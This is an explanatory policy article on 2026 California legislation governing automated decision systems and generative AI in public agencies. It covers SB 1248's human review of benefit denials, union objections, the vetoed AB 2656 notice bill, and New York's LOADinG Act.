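Senator Christopher Cabaldon's 2026 bill, SB 1248, would have allowed more automation but required human review of refusals. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026), a state agency could not have used the output of an "automated decision system" as the sole basis for denying a benefit or licence unless another law expressly allowed it. A person would have had to review any output that suggested a refusal before the agency acted on it. Agencies would also have had to check samples of the output for accuracy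 and monitor it for bias.

Cabaldon argued for the bill on grounds of speed and due process. He said that CalFresh and Medi-Cal applicants can wait weeks or months, and that caseworkers in his district had described the strain of the backlog. If software approved the clear cases, staff could concentrate on the difficult ones. He cited Medicaid programmes in which automation had raised successful renewals by 21.6 percentage points and reduced procedural denials by 8.3. He also wanted safeguards in place before agencies adopted the software widely, because safeguards would be harder to add after people had been harmed. Elevate California, the bill's only registered supporter, made a similar case for licensing boards with backlogs of routine applications.

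The bill would have helped those applicants less than this suggests. It covered state agencies, but counties decide most CalFresh and Medi-Cal cases. Its definition of an automated decision system required machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so it might not have included the rules engines that wrongly ended coverage in Tennessee and elsewhere. The bill also did not clearly cover procedural denials, such as ending someone's benefits over a missing form.

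The committee's staff also found that the bill did not make clear whether an agency had to tell applicants about the software or could just record its use internally, and that it had no enforcement scheme. One Senate committee had passed the bill 13 to 0, but it was held in committee in May 2026.

### Why unions opposed required human review

The California Federation of Labor Unions, AFSCME and SEIU California opposed SB 1248. They argued that public employees should be "in command" of any software that affects their work, and that a person who reviews only refusals is merely "in the loop". They objected that the bill would leave other, equally important decisions without the same human oversight.

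That objection is strongest for professional licences, which the bill also covered. If software approves an unqualified nurse, patients may be hurt, while a wrongly approved benefits claim usually does less damage. The bill's text was also less clear than either side suggested. Another clause required an employee or other authorised person to verify any output that might materially affect services before the agency relied on it. If read broadly, this clause would have covered approvals too and removed much of the time saving Cabaldon wanted.

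The unions also argued that the bill had no clear standard for human review. Agencies could have set different standards, and employees could have been blamed for the results of systems they had not chosen and could not audit. Research on automation bias supports this concern.

Concern about jobs also gave the unions a reason to oppose SB 1248, even if its human reviews worked perfectly. The coalition warned that automation could, over time, lead to deskilling, reclassified positions and displacement, and that managers could use the same systems to monitor staff. The bill contained no protection against layoffs. An agency could have complied fully while software took over most approvals, leaving fewer employees to handle refusals.

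Keeping staff in charge of approvals could also be expensive. Software renewed coverage for 755,759 Medi-Cal members whose renewals were due in February 2025. If a worker had spent ten minutes checking each renewal, the checks would have taken about 126,000 hours, or a month's work for about 900 full-time workers who each spend 140 hours a month on cases. The unions did not ask for this particular check, but a general rule against automatic approval could become this costly. Members could also lose coverage if the checks fell behind.

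### The 45-day notice bill

AB 2656 would have required a public employer to give a union 45 days' written notice before developing, buying or requiring the use of generative AI to do work within the union members' job classifications. Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris wrote the bill, and the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police unions, sponsored it.

The argument for the bill was that employees know what their jobs involve. An eligibility worker might notice that a proposed voice agent has no question about why someone's work hours fell, and a call taker might point out that callers often confuse two local streets. Managers could then fix such problems before the software went live. Petrie-Norris also said that unions were justifiably worried about AI replacing or diminishing jobs, according to the Assembly Committee on Public Employment and Retirement's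 *AB 2656* (2026).

Notice under the bill would have given a union time to ask for negotiations over a purchase's effects on staff, but not the power to block the purchase. California's public employers must already bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, though not over decisions that are essentially management's to make. Even then, a union can often bargain over a decision's effects, such as layoffs, workloads or training. A county might therefore be free to choose a voice agent but have to negotiate about the staff whose work the agent takes over.

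Counties and other local agencies said this made the bill unnecessary. They also objected that it would cover harmless tools, such as the notetaking features in Zoom and Teams, and add to the burden of AB 339. That law, in force since January 2026, requires local agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before contracting out work in their job classifications, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Public Agency Legislative Roundup* (2025). The counties called it "incredibly burdensome" in staff time, legal resources and training, but the committee's account of their argument includes no figures.

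AB 2656 partly overlapped with AB 339. A 911 centre that hired a company to answer its non-emergency line with a voice agent might already have to give notice under AB 339. AB 2656 would have extended coverage to tools that an agency built itself or bought as ordinary software. The delay could also matter, because a county that decided on 1 December to buy an AI assistant for the new Medi-Cal rules would have had to wait until 15 January, two weeks after the rules began.

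Senators narrowed the bill in July. The April version covered any decision to "utilize" generative AI, while the final text applied only when an employer developed the AI, bought it or required its use, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2656* (2026). An employee who chose to draft a letter with a free chatbot would no longer have triggered the notice. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 2. Cities and a broad coalition still urged a veto, according to Cal Cities' *Everything cities need to know about the heated last days of session* (2026), and Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

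He had already rejected a notice requirement in 2025, when he vetoed SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated decisions about workers. In his veto message, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". The counties made much the same complaint about Zoom and Teams, although AB 2656, unlike SB 7, concerned software that does workers' work rather than software that manages them.

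AB 2656 also applied only to generative AI, so it would not have covered many of the failures in benefits and dispatch. It would probably have covered a conversational voice agent, but not a rules engine like TEDS or the phone program that disconnected callers in Missouri.

### What California and New York protect instead

Newsom signed other union-backed AI bills that day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that unions won seven of the nine bills on their priority list, and that the two he vetoed concerned health care workers. AB 2656 was therefore not among the nine.

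One of the new laws, SB 947, bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* had listed it among the bills that would regulate public agencies. The law gives eligibility workers a right to human judgement that Medi-Cal clients have only when they appeal.

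California has also begun to reserve whole jobs for people. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Newsom signed two such laws earlier in September. AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be human, and SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI. Another new law, AB 1609, requires businesses to connect customers with a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. The federation listed no similar law that reserves the jobs of eligibility workers or 911 call takers for people, or that requires county benefits offices to connect callers with a person.

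New York's LOADinG Act comes closer to what the unions wanted from SB 1248. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems in areas such as public assistance, along with regular impact assessments. It also said AI could not displace state employees or weaken their rights under union contracts. An amendment in early 2025 kept the job protections but replaced much of the oversight with an inventory of state AI systems and disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions. The law now protects state employees from being replaced by software more than it protects benefits applicants from software errors.
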